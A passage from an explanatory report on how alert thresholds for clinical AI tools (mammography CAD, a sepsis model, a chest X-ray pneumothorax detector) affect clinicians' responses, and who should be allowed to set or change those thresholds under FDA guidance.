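- About 70% of the alerts in the second cockpit experiment were correct, far more than in any of Zheng's conditions. Wickens and Colcombe themselves warn against extending their result to rare events. In real screening with two marks per woman, fewer than 1% of the marks could be correct.
- The cockpit alert lit up the edge of the whole display or spoke a warning, so the pilot had to search all of it. A mark on a mammogram draws the eye to one place, possibly at the expense of the rest.
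- Pilots sometimes responded about a second later when false alarms were common. This gave them more time to see where an aircraft was heading, and the researchers think it may explain part of the gain. A mammogram doesn't become clearer if the radiologist waits.

The cockpit result is therefore good evidence that a threshold can be too high, but weak evidence that a very low one is harmless. Both experiments were also small, and the pilots' large improvement is still partly unexplained.

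Other mammography studies suggest that readers can follow the software too often as well as too rarely. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancer was found after a negative screening. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case. With its help, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of women with cancer, up from 32.2%. They also called back healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%, and all 19 called back more women than they had without the software.

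It is also unclear whether a large number of marks makes readers ignore the correct ones. In the British CADET II trial, readers dismissed 16 cancers that the software had marked correctly. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reports that the researchers found no link between these dismissals and the number or size of the marks.

At a low threshold, clinicians who followed the classifier too readily would call back many more healthy people. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on a product that sorted mammograms by risk and produced 3,625 false positives in its "elevated" category and another 7,365 in its "intermediate" one. Radiologists who felt obliged to call back everyone in both categories would call back about three times as many healthy women as they would if they acted only on the "elevated" category.

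### AI as the first of two readers

In double reading, how much a first reader's false alarm or miss matters depends on how the second reader responds. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI product read each case first. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomized who read first and whether the second reader knew if the first was AI.

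They set the AI's threshold to match the average recall of the human first readers, which gave it a much lower specificity:

| First reader | Recall, first reader alone | Specificity, first reader alone | Final recall | Final specificity | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| AI | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, reducing the gap in specificity from 13 percentage points to 4. With the first reader's correctness held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after AI as after a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower after AI because it gave them many more errors to correct.

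The recall figures are more worrying. AI and human first readers found almost the same share of cancers, but second readers raised recall by about 6 points after a radiologist and by less than 2 after AI. One reason is that they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, perhaps out of the same scepticism that led them to reject its false alarms. If they had accepted those 13 marks, final recall after AI would have been about 92%, slightly higher than after a radiologist.

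The low specificity may have caused that scepticism, since the researchers gave second readers the AI's performance figures in advance and some had used it before. But the study tested only one threshold, so it can't confirm this. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, and second readers might then have trusted the remaining marks more. The AI would also have marked fewer cancers, though, and second readers often failed to catch missed ones. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 20 of 52 misses and 193 of 394 false alarms.

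Knowing whether the first reader was AI seems to have helped second readers correct errors. They did so in 19.1% of cases when they knew (about 84 of 440) and in 13.6% when they didn't (about 60 of 440).

The conditions were also very different from ordinary screening. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After adjustment for the usual rarity of cancer, they would have called back 168 to 208 women per 1,000, whereas English programmes call back about 75 per 1,000 at a first screening and 30 at later ones. One of the researchers works for the AI's manufacturer.

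### More disagreements to settle

When two readers work independently, replacing one of them with AI saves a reading but can add arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel settles disagreements.

According to Sossavi and colleagues, arbitration increased by 38% in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist, although cancer detection did not decline. They report an 11% increase in an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues in the Australian programme, where AI reduced total human readings by 41%. Choosing the threshold with arbitration in mind could have limited that increase.

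How much these percentages affect staff depends on how often two readers disagree. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) examined 401,682 English screenings in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. Two radiologists or other trained readers disagreed on 64 of every 1,000 first screenings and 28 of every 1,000 later ones. A 38% increase would add about 24 disagreements per 1,000 first screenings and 11 per 1,000 later ones. For most programmes, that is little extra work compared with the 1,000 readings removed.

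A lower threshold could make it a much higher one. If one reader flags more women than the other, they must disagree on at least the difference:

minimum disagreement rate = AI's alert rate − human reader's call-back rate

In England, first readers wanted to call back 3.9% of women at later screenings. If AI flagged 10%, it would disagree with the first reader on at least 61 women per 1,000, who would go to arbitration. That is more than twice as many as with two human readers. Quinn and colleagues found that human readers also agreed least when both called back many women, apparently because they chose different ones.

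Arbitration panels also decide whether to act on an AI flag. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that among women the panels called back, cancer was more common in those flagged by AI than in those flagged by a radiologist. The panels may therefore have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. If so, they probably dismissed some cancers that they would have pursued if a radiologist had flagged them, and lowering the threshold would give them more of the flags they distrust.

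Using AI for triage instead of as an independent reader avoids the problem. Sossavi and colleagues cite the Swedish MASAI trial, in which triage roughly halved the workload without increasing the number of women called back.

### First reactions during a colonoscopy

False alarms take up time even when clinicians don't mind them. In *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions* (van Berkel, Opie and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists watched 14 short colonoscopy videos, which they could play forwards or backwards with a game controller. Each video contained one circle imitating an AI alert, which surrounded a polyp in six videos and something harmless, such as bubbles or mucus, in the other eight.

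The endoscopists slowed down within about half a second of any alert, true or false, but stayed slow for longer when there was a real polyp. They did not consider the false alerts a major hindrance, and some thought a second look was worthwhile anyway. The more experienced ones found the alerts less useful and more of a nuisance. One consultant warned that with too many false positives "the endoscopist will stop using the system".

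Fourteen videos can't show whether that would happen. Alarm fatigue develops over weeks or months of use, when alerts compete with other work.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a sensitive alert. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that it had failed to identify two thirds of patients with sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This is a weak defence, because the model could only have missed more patients at a higher threshold.

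A later evaluation covered 145,885 hospital encounters at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours, recall was 14.7% and precision 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. The median warning time was zero minutes. Staff who learned to ignore this alert would have missed little useful information, so their low compliance would have been a reasonable response to a poor classifier.

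Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, and found the threshold that gave 60% recall at each. The alert rates follow from their figures:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision | Alert rate |
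|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | about 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | about 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | about 8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | about 5% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had a precision of only 7% to 14% at the same recall. But three quarters or more of its alerts are still false, and staff in Michigan would get an alert for almost one patient in five. The four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, even though all of them had tuned the model to their own patients. In a statement to TechTarget, Epic pointed to this built-in local tuning as its answer to differences between hospitals. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

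Even these figures understate what staff experience, because they count each patient once. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction in 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston, using a threshold of 25 and a version of the software without local tuning. Counted by patient, recall was 62% and precision was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each correct one. When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

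Tuttle and colleagues doubt that clinicians would tolerate this for long. They could not test it, because the software ran in the background without showing its alerts to anyone.

Hospitals often reduce the burden by muting the alert for some hours after it fires, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. This spares staff repeat alerts without raising the threshold, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm earlier in their stay, and muting then suppresses the alert that would have come at the right time. A nurse who doesn't know that the alert is muted may take the silence as a sign that the patient is fine.

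## Can clinicians set the threshold well themselves?

Clinicians know things about their patients and workload that a manufacturer can't, which is a good reason to let them adjust the threshold. But when researchers have let people choose alarm settings, they have often chosen ones noticeably different from the best setting. Experience may not correct such errors, because a clinician notices a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss.

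### Why clinicians want control

For *It depends* (2024), Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues held 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists at seven hospitals and clinics in Denmark and Kenya. The radiologists tried mock-ups and working prototypes of a chest X-ray program, including one with a separate threshold for each finding.

A senior Danish radiologist wanted a lower threshold for pneumothorax, because every case matters, and a higher one for fibrosis (scarring of the lung), which isn't critical. A senior Kenyan radiologist reasoned similarly. A pneumothorax may need a chest tube, while a doctor can treat a suspected infection even if the X-ray looks normal.

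Other preferences depended more on who was reading the scan than on the disease. Junior and senior radiologists leaned towards a high threshold for trainees, because doubtful findings might confuse them. A senior radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital wanted colleagues to choose their own settings because their skills differ. The same radiologist expected managers of private hospitals, who worry about lawsuits, to insist on flagging every small finding, which would irritate some radiologists.

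Another Kenyan radiologist thought of lowering the threshold on Fridays, so that no urgent X-ray would wait over the weekend. Whether this is a good idea depends on numbers the radiologist can't see. With a list of 100 X-rays each Friday, 3% of which show a pneumothorax, lowering the Annalise threshold from 0.400 to 0.200 would move about 14 X-rays to the front instead of 6 and flag one extra pneumothorax roughly every five Fridays.

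One radiologist called the settings "a bit arbitrary" because the effect of changing them was unknown. The final prototype showed an estimate of false positives, but radiologists still found it hard to picture what that would mean in practice. One radiologist wanted to try different settings on real work and see how many cases the program missed or overcalled. Zając and colleagues recommend letting users adjust thresholds, but they did not measure whether the settings users chose improved their work.

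Clinicians also complain when they have no control over thresholds. In *Qualitative Exploration of Anesthesia Providers' Perceptions Regarding Philips Visual Patient Avatar*, a survey about a display of patients' vital signs, 33 of 163 comments concerned alarm limits that the department had fixed. Some staff wanted to adjust the limits for individual patients, such as those having chest surgery, for whom low oxygen levels may be expected.

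People may be more willing to use a program if they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated, with 180 participants, an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. When participants could adjust a model's predictions, 73.9% chose to rely on the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. However, adjusting individual predictions is different from setting a threshold, and willingness to use a program is only useful if people use it well.

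### Students with an adjustable alarm

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) measured how close people come to the best threshold. They gave 72 industrial engineering students a simulated factory job in which an alarm showed red if a product was probably faulty and green if it was probably intact. The students set the alarm's threshold and decided whether to produce each product. They had no other information about the products, so the best strategy was to choose a good threshold and then follow the alarm.

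The students set the threshold for each batch of 40 products and could change it after every ten. The researchers told them whether 15% or 85% of the batch was faulty and how many points they would lose for each type of error. In some batches they lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others it was the other way round. After every product, they learned whether they had been right.

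One group received only this information. A second group could also see the alarm's recall and specificity at each threshold. A third group saw the alarm's predictive values, meaning its precision and the share of green products that were intact.

Students in every group set thresholds that were off the optimum. Those who saw predictive values lost 8.67 points per product on average, those who saw recall and specificity lost 9.87, and those with no extra information lost 11.75. Only the difference between 8.67 and 11.75 was statistically significant. Judging from the published figures, a student who used the best thresholds and always followed the alarm would have lost about 5 points. Poor thresholds explain only part of the extra loss, because students also overruled the alarm in 5–10% of decisions.

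On average, students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Those who saw predictive values moved it by about the right amount when the share of faulty products changed, but only about a tenth as far as they should have when the costs changed. Those who saw recall and specificity moved it about a third of the right distance when the share changed and a little over 40% when the costs changed.

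The next table uses each group's average threshold to estimate how much more it would lose than the best one, if students always followed the alarm:

| Faulty products | Costlier error | Extra loss with predictive values | Extra loss with recall and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 11% | 4% |
| 15% | False alarm | 8% | 41% |
| 85% | Miss | 9% | 74% |
| 85% | False alarm | 12% | 12% |

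Predictive values were the better guide overall, but they were the worse guide in the top row, where faults are uncommon and misses are serious. That row most resembles medical screening.

A second experiment, with 57 students, had similar results. In one type of batch, 30% of products were faulty and a miss was 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold would have missed about 6% of the faults. The average threshold missed 14% in the group that saw predictive values and 8% in the group that saw recall and specificity. But across all batches, students who saw predictive values again had the best average score.

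The students' accounts help to explain this. Many said they looked for a threshold that gave about 95% on one of the two figures they saw and about 85% on the other. That rule works only if a good setting has such figures, and in medicine good settings often don't. At 3% prevalence, the pneumothorax detector's precision is 46% at a threshold of 0.400 and lower at every other setting on the manufacturer's list. A radiologist who insisted on 80% precision would have to raise the threshold above 0.400 and miss more than 9% of cases.

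Botzer and colleagues expected that people following the rule would set extremely high thresholds for very rare faults and detect very few of them, but they did not test this prediction. They recommend calculating thresholds from a model and setting them automatically where possible.

### Satisfaction and performance

In an earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Yet according to Botzer and colleagues, they did almost as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. This may be because the total harm from errors changes slowly near the best threshold, as it does for the pneumothorax detector, so a small move in the wrong direction makes little difference.

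Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, found that people can like having control without doing better. They compared two versions of a forecasting program. In one, users chose the forecasting model and the look of the screen. In the other, the program chose the best model automatically, and the researchers told users about this advantage.

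People who could choose the forecasting model were much more satisfied with the forecasts, but they chose poor models about half the time, and their final forecasts were slightly less accurate overall. Those who picked a nearly optimal model did much better than people who had no choice. Choosing may have made them more involved in the task, but people who choose good models may also be better forecasters.

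The most favourable evidence for letting users set the threshold comes from *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019). In a simulated computer security task, participants who chose their own threshold trusted the warnings more, acted on them more often and performed better than participants with a fixed low threshold. But users preferred high thresholds, which produce fewer false alarms. The improvement may have come from this rather than from having a choice, in which case a fixed higher threshold would have worked as well. A comparison with people given the same high threshold without a choice would show whether choosing made a difference.

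Participants who were more willing to take financial risks also chose higher thresholds. Letting personal preference set the threshold may be acceptable in computer security, but in a hospital the patient would bear the risk. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds mainly for less safety-related work.

### Why experience is a poor teacher

Botzer's students knew the penalty for each error and found out immediately when they had made one. Clinicians rarely have either advantage. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) point out that it is hard to work out the correct threshold, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and hard to collect the necessary information.

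False alarms are easy to notice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, a Kenyan clinic chain, tested a program that warns clinicians about possible problems in their care. When the threshold was too low, it was immediately obvious that there were too many warnings. The effect of a threshold that is too high is much harder to see, as with missed cancers in mammography.

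Even a radiologist who eventually learned every patient's diagnosis would need a very long time to compare two settings. Suppose one setting finds 90% of pneumothoraces, another finds 95%, and 3% of X-rays show a pneumothorax. In 1,000 X-rays there are 30 cases, so the software would miss about three at the first setting and one or two at the second. Chance can easily hide that difference, because even at the 90% setting there is a 41% chance that the software misses two or fewer of the 30.

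The radiologist would need about 435 cases at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding that many cases would take about 14,500 X-rays per setting, or 290 working days at 50 X-rays a day.

False alarms accumulate much faster. The Annalise thresholds of 0.400 and 0.300 have recall of roughly 90% and 95%, and they wrongly flag 3.3% and 5.9% of X-rays without a pneumothorax. By the same statistical standard, telling these rates apart takes about 1,050 X-rays per setting, or 21 working days at each. The radiologist would know within a couple of months that the lower threshold caused more false alarms, but would need more than two years to confirm that it found more disease. Someone who adjusts the threshold by experience alone will probably raise it too far.

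A department can learn much faster than an individual. Ten radiologists who pooled their results would reach 14,500 X-rays in 29 working days, although someone would still have to find out which patients had a pneumothorax.

### Different thresholds for different people

The best threshold may also vary with the user's skill. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) tested this with 47 people, mostly students, who corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker. Each person edited two easy and two difficult passages, using a sensitive version of the checker for one passage at each difficulty level and a more specific version for the other.

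An easy passage had 13 misspelled words. The sensitive version marked all 13 but also wrongly marked nine correct words. The specific version missed six of the misspelled words and wrongly marked three correct ones. Each version therefore made nine errors, and the question was which errors people could correct.

On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive version, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive version, and the choice of version made almost no difference to the better ones. A simple rule such as "sensitive alerts for beginners" would therefore have been right only for the difficult passages.

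The 30% is the largest effect in the study. Across all participants, the effect was smaller, with the sensitive version reducing the average number of errors from 7.5 to 6.8 on easy passages and from 12.0 to 11.6 on difficult ones. The researchers also identified the better editors partly from the same errors they used to compare the two versions. When they measured ability with a separate dictation test instead, they found no statistically significant difference by ability in the threshold's effect on easy passages. The evidence that the best threshold depends on the combination of ability and difficulty was stronger.

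Afterwards, 35 participants said which version they preferred. They were not significantly more likely to choose the one that had worked better for them. Good spellers chose no better than poor ones, and people for whom the version made a large difference chose no better than those for whom it made little. The study may have been too small to detect a modest ability to choose well, but it gives little reason to rely on people's preferences when choosing a version for them.

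Professional sleep scorers differ at least as much. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight of them to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain recordings. The scorers first worked alone, then revised their marks after seeing the suggestions of a program whose threshold the researchers had chosen by F2. The researchers derived a consensus from the scorers' own marks and the original clinical ones, and it contained 76 arousals. Three of the scorers show how much the benefit varied:

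| Scorer | Arousals found, alone → with AI | False positives, alone → with AI | Extra false positives per extra arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 → 65 | 13 → 67 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 56 → 75 | 156 → 236 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 62 → 64 | 40 → 69 | 14.5 |

Scorer 8 marked few arousals when working alone and gained a lot from a sensitive program, while scorer 1 had already found most of them and gained little except false positives. This supports the Kenyan radiologist's point that one setting doesn't suit all colleagues. It doesn't show that either scorer would have chosen the right setting, and the study did not test how a higher threshold would have affected scorer 1.

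### How far the results carry over to clinicians

Gadala and colleagues argue that spell-checking and reading X-rays are similar enough to compare usefully. In both, a person searches for a pattern and has to combine their own impression with what they know about the software's errors. They also report that in both fields, more able users were more likely to miss something when the software had missed it. But they say that the size and even the direction of the effects are specific to each application and have to be measured in each one.

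Unlike radiologists, the students in the factory experiment couldn't inspect what the alarm had flagged, so a threshold that is too low may do less harm in radiology than it did there. In other ways the students' task was easier, because faults were common, the costs were known and feedback was immediate. If they still set thresholds too cautiously, there is little reason to expect clinicians to do better when 3% of patients have the disease and nobody has stated how harmful a miss is. Clinicians' thresholds probably won't be exactly as far from the best setting as the students' were, though.

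Intensive care provides some evidence about real clinicians, who have long been able to adjust the alarm limits on patient monitors. These limits are easier to understand than an AI threshold, because a nurse knows what 50 heartbeats a minute means but has no similar feeling for a score of 0.3. Even so, *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that half of the patients' alarm settings stayed at the hospital's default for the whole stay.

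When staff did change the heart rate limits, the median number of heart rate alarms was 0.46 per hour before the first adjustment and 0.65 after it, but the difference was not significant. In one case, staff lowered the limit from 50 to 48 beats per minute after two alarms. The patient's heart rate then kept dipping just below 48 and set off 41 more alarms in 2.6 hours. Like the students, the staff had moved the setting in the right direction but not far enough.

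Larger changes can reduce the number of alarms that need no action. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study in which adjusting heart rate and breathing rate limits by about 15% cut these alarms by up to 43%. The review urges caution about such results, and a fall in unnecessary alarms doesn't show whether staff also missed more emergencies.

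Lack of time is another obstacle. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* reports that nurses adjust limits in consultation with physicians to avoid unnecessary alarms, but that staff mostly paused or ignored all but the most serious alarms. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, note that competing demands and alarm fatigue may keep nurses from customising alarms. Staff who most need better settings may therefore be the least likely to change them.

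No published trial appears to have let clinicians set the threshold of a diagnostic AI and compared their results with a fixed setting. The closest reader study is *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, in which six radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients using two versions of the same software, one tuned for sensitivity and one for specificity. For nodules, masses and consolidations, the radiologists' specificity was higher with the version tuned for specificity, and their recall did not differ significantly. The setting affected their decisions, but the researchers, not the radiologists, had chosen both versions, and six readers may be too few to reveal a small loss of recall.

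After using the sleep program at its threshold of 0.11, four of the eight scorers in Kraft's study wanted a higher threshold and one wanted a lower one. We would expect this from Meyer and Sheridan's argument, but the four may still be right. At 0.11, the program found 73 of the 76 arousals in the consensus scoring and produced 137 false positives. A threshold of 0.29 would have raised its F1 from 0.51 to 0.59. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed arousal does, which F1 doesn't measure.

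### Information that would help users choose

Botzer's results suggest showing both predictive values and recall, since each misled students in different situations. Percentages may not be enough, though, because people tend to look for high ones. A radiologist who reads 250 X-rays a week could instead be shown that, at 3% prevalence, lowering the Annalise detector's threshold from 0.400 to 0.300 would add about six false alarms a week and flag one more pneumothorax about every three weeks. Researchers would have to test whether such figures lead to better choices, especially since Zając's radiologists struggled with an estimate of false positives alone.

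Local data make such estimates more trustworthy. Rudolph and colleagues produced graphs that link the recall at each threshold to the alert rate among a hospital's own inpatients or outpatients. A department could also let radiologists try a threshold on stored X-rays, as one radiologist in Zając's study asked to do. For the change from 0.400 to 0.300, only about 265 of every 10,000 X-rays score between the two thresholds, and 13 of those would show a pneumothorax. Reviewing these X-rays would show radiologists the kind of case that the higher threshold misses, which they almost never see in daily work.

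Gadala and colleagues doubt that feedback on performance is a proven remedy. They would prefer suppliers to test each product with representative users and tasks and turn the results into guidelines. They report that some products come with adjustable thresholds but no guidance, and cite a breast cancer detection product with nine combinations of settings. They also mention thresholds that adjust automatically, such as an alarm threshold for newborns in intensive care that changes as the baby gains weight.

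Six of the eight sleep scorers opposed giving each user a slider, and Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three vetted presets instead. A short menu limits how bad a user's choice can be. For the pneumothorax detector, if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the worst threshold on the manufacturer's full list leads to 30% more harm than the best one. If the menu offered only 0.250, 0.300 and 0.350, the worst choice would lead to 11% more harm.

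## Who should be allowed to change the threshold, and how can changes be overseen?

A short menu of thresholds limits the harm from a bad choice, but someone still has to choose a setting, and a different person may need to check whether it was wrong. A radiologist knows which missed findings would hurt patients most but sees too few cases to compare the settings.

### Four ways to share control

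| Who controls the threshold | Who can detect a bad setting | Who should answer for a case missed because of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fixes it | The maker, if hospitals send back results | Mainly the maker, but also a hospital that knew of a problem and carried on |
| The hospital chooses from a tested menu | The hospital, by comparing its results with the published ones | The maker if the published figures were wrong, the hospital if it chose carelessly |
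| The hospital sets any value | Only the hospital, because the maker may never have tested that value | Mainly the hospital |
| Each clinician sets a value | Hardly anyone, because each setting produces too few cases | The clinician, but also the hospital that handed over the control |

The last column describes what would be fair, which may differ from what a court would decide. In their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies note that clinicians have historically been responsible for substandard care, but that when AI is involved, liability may also extend to the developer and the institution.

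A fixed threshold makes problems easier to find because results from every hospital can be pooled. Distinguishing 90% recall from 95% takes about 435 pneumothoraces at each setting, as calculated in the previous section. A hospital that sees 300 a year would need almost a year and a half per setting, while 20 such hospitals using the same setting would need less than a month. But a fixed threshold can be badly wrong for a particular hospital, as the tuberculosis programmes found, and that hospital can then only complain or stop using the product.

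If clinicians each choose their own threshold, even colleagues in the same department can't pool their results. Individual settings also make little sense for a worklist, because the software usually has to sort the X-rays before anyone knows who will read them. They are more practical for marks that appear while a clinician reads, where changing the setting affects only that clinician's patients.

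Some hospitals build their own models, so they choose the threshold themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These models would be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Such a centre has no outside maker to share the blame for a bad threshold, and no published figures from elsewhere to compare its results with.

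### What the FDA asks of makers

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI-enabled devices in the United States. It lists alert thresholds among the elements that users may be able to configure. If a threshold is adjustable, the company should tell the agency:

- who makes the decision (a clinician, an administrator or a patient, for example) and what training or qualifications they need
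- whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network
- how users can tell which setting is active
- what predefined operating points are available, how each one performs, and how the company selected them for the device's approved use
- how the adjustable settings might affect users' decisions

The product's instructions should also explain when a different setting is appropriate. This would address Gadala and colleagues' complaint about products that lack such guidance. The FDA counts administrators who decide how to deploy a device as users, so a manager who picks the threshold should get this information too.

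The draft also recommends reporting performance at each operating point for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages or X-rays from different machines. These estimates are useful but often imprecise. Annalise's original pneumothorax test set had 413 positive X-rays, so a subgroup with a tenth of them would have 41. If the software found 39, its recall would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 84% to 99%. That interval extends beyond both ends of the range of overall recall across the manufacturer's five settings, which is 90.7% to 97.1%. The FDA asks for confidence intervals with all performance estimates, which lets readers see this uncertainty.

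The effect on users' decisions is the hardest item to answer well. To answer it with evidence rather than speculation, a company could have clinicians read the same cases at its lowest and highest thresholds. This would show whether they start ignoring alerts at the lowest threshold or overlooking unflagged disease at the highest.

The FDA states that its guidance is not binding on companies and that "should" means a recommendation. Its reviewers can still request more information before they clear a product.

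The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put finalising it on the B-list, below its top priorities, in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in 2026 that the agency was reviewing comments and planned to issue a final version. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

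### Menus of tested settings

With a menu of preset thresholds, a regulator can examine several operating points at once, and a hospital can later switch between them without another review. For example, the FDA's clearance file for Annalise's pneumothorax classifier gives the recall and specificity of each of its five settings, so a hospital that moves the threshold from 0.300 to 0.250 is still using a setting whose results the agency has seen.

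Menus of threshold settings become harder to oversee as they grow. Hologic's breast cancer detection product, which Gadala and colleagues cite, has nine combinations of settings. A chest X-ray product with five findings and five settings for each would have 3,125. The maker can test the recall for each finding separately, but the total number of alerts depends on the combination. If each finding has a 5% false alarm rate and the errors are unrelated, 23% of X-rays with none of the five findings still get at least one alert. If the rate is 10%, 41% do. A hospital therefore needs a limit on the total alert rate as well as a sensible setting for each finding.

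In 2021, the European Patent Office published an application, *Methods and Systems for Tuning a Static Model*, for a way to choose from such a menu automatically. The method runs the software on a set of medical images, calculates how well it performs at every available operating point, and selects one of these points for future patients. The stated aim is to adjust performance "without retraining the model or triggering a new regulatory clearance". A related US patent followed in 2024.

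This is a reasonable design if the regulator has already reviewed every operating point on the menu. Using local images would help with the differences between clinics described earlier. But a patent doesn't establish that a device regulator would agree that no new clearance is needed. Local tuning also needs enough confirmed cases. With only 20, as in the earlier example, the software could easily pick the wrong setting by chance, and users might trust the choice too much because it was automatic. The software should show how many confirmed cases it used, and keep the current setting if there are too few.

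### When the maker changes the threshold

Makers also change thresholds, usually in a software update. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application to the FDA. Changing a default threshold could easily be such a change, because it alters which patients get an alert.

A company can ask the FDA to authorise changes in advance by submitting a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what their effects might be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without a separate application. The FDA explains this process in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaces a final version from December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025),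 in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

In the December 2024 version, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use and should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. Examples include better performance after retraining and compatibility with new scanners.

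A threshold change could meet these conditions, but it doesn't fit them well. Moving the threshold can't reduce both misses and false alarms, as retraining can, so the company would have to argue that the new balance is better for patients. That requires judging how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The FDA suggests that companies explain how they will check that a gain in sensitivity doesn't reduce specificity unacceptably.

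Suppose a plan allowed the maker to lower the default pneumothorax threshold from 0.300 if recall rose and specificity stayed at 90% or more. On Annalise's published figures, 0.250 would pass with a specificity of 91.9%, while 0.200 would fail with 88.2%. If the maker tried 0.200, it would have to record the failure and leave the threshold unchanged.

The FDA also wants companies to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original one. The comparison with the original matters for thresholds because small changes can add up. Lowering the pneumothorax threshold from 0.400 to 0.200 in four steps reduces specificity by 1.1, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Each step would pass a rule that allowed specificity to fall by up to four points from the previous version, even though the total fall is 8.5 points.

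A plan can include different changes for different sites, which suits a product that needs a lower threshold in one hospital than in another. The company then has to describe the local conditions that justify a change, and the instructions should reflect each site's version. If the software makes changes automatically, the FDA suggests limiting how far they can go. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can take legal action if the company doesn't follow the plan.

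These plans cover changes the manufacturer makes. A hospital that switches to another cleared setting is using the product as designed, so it has no plan to follow unless it writes its own.

### What the EU AI Act implies

Articles 13 (instructions for use) and 14 (human oversight) of the EU's AI Act both affect how an adjustable threshold should work, although neither mentions decision thresholds.

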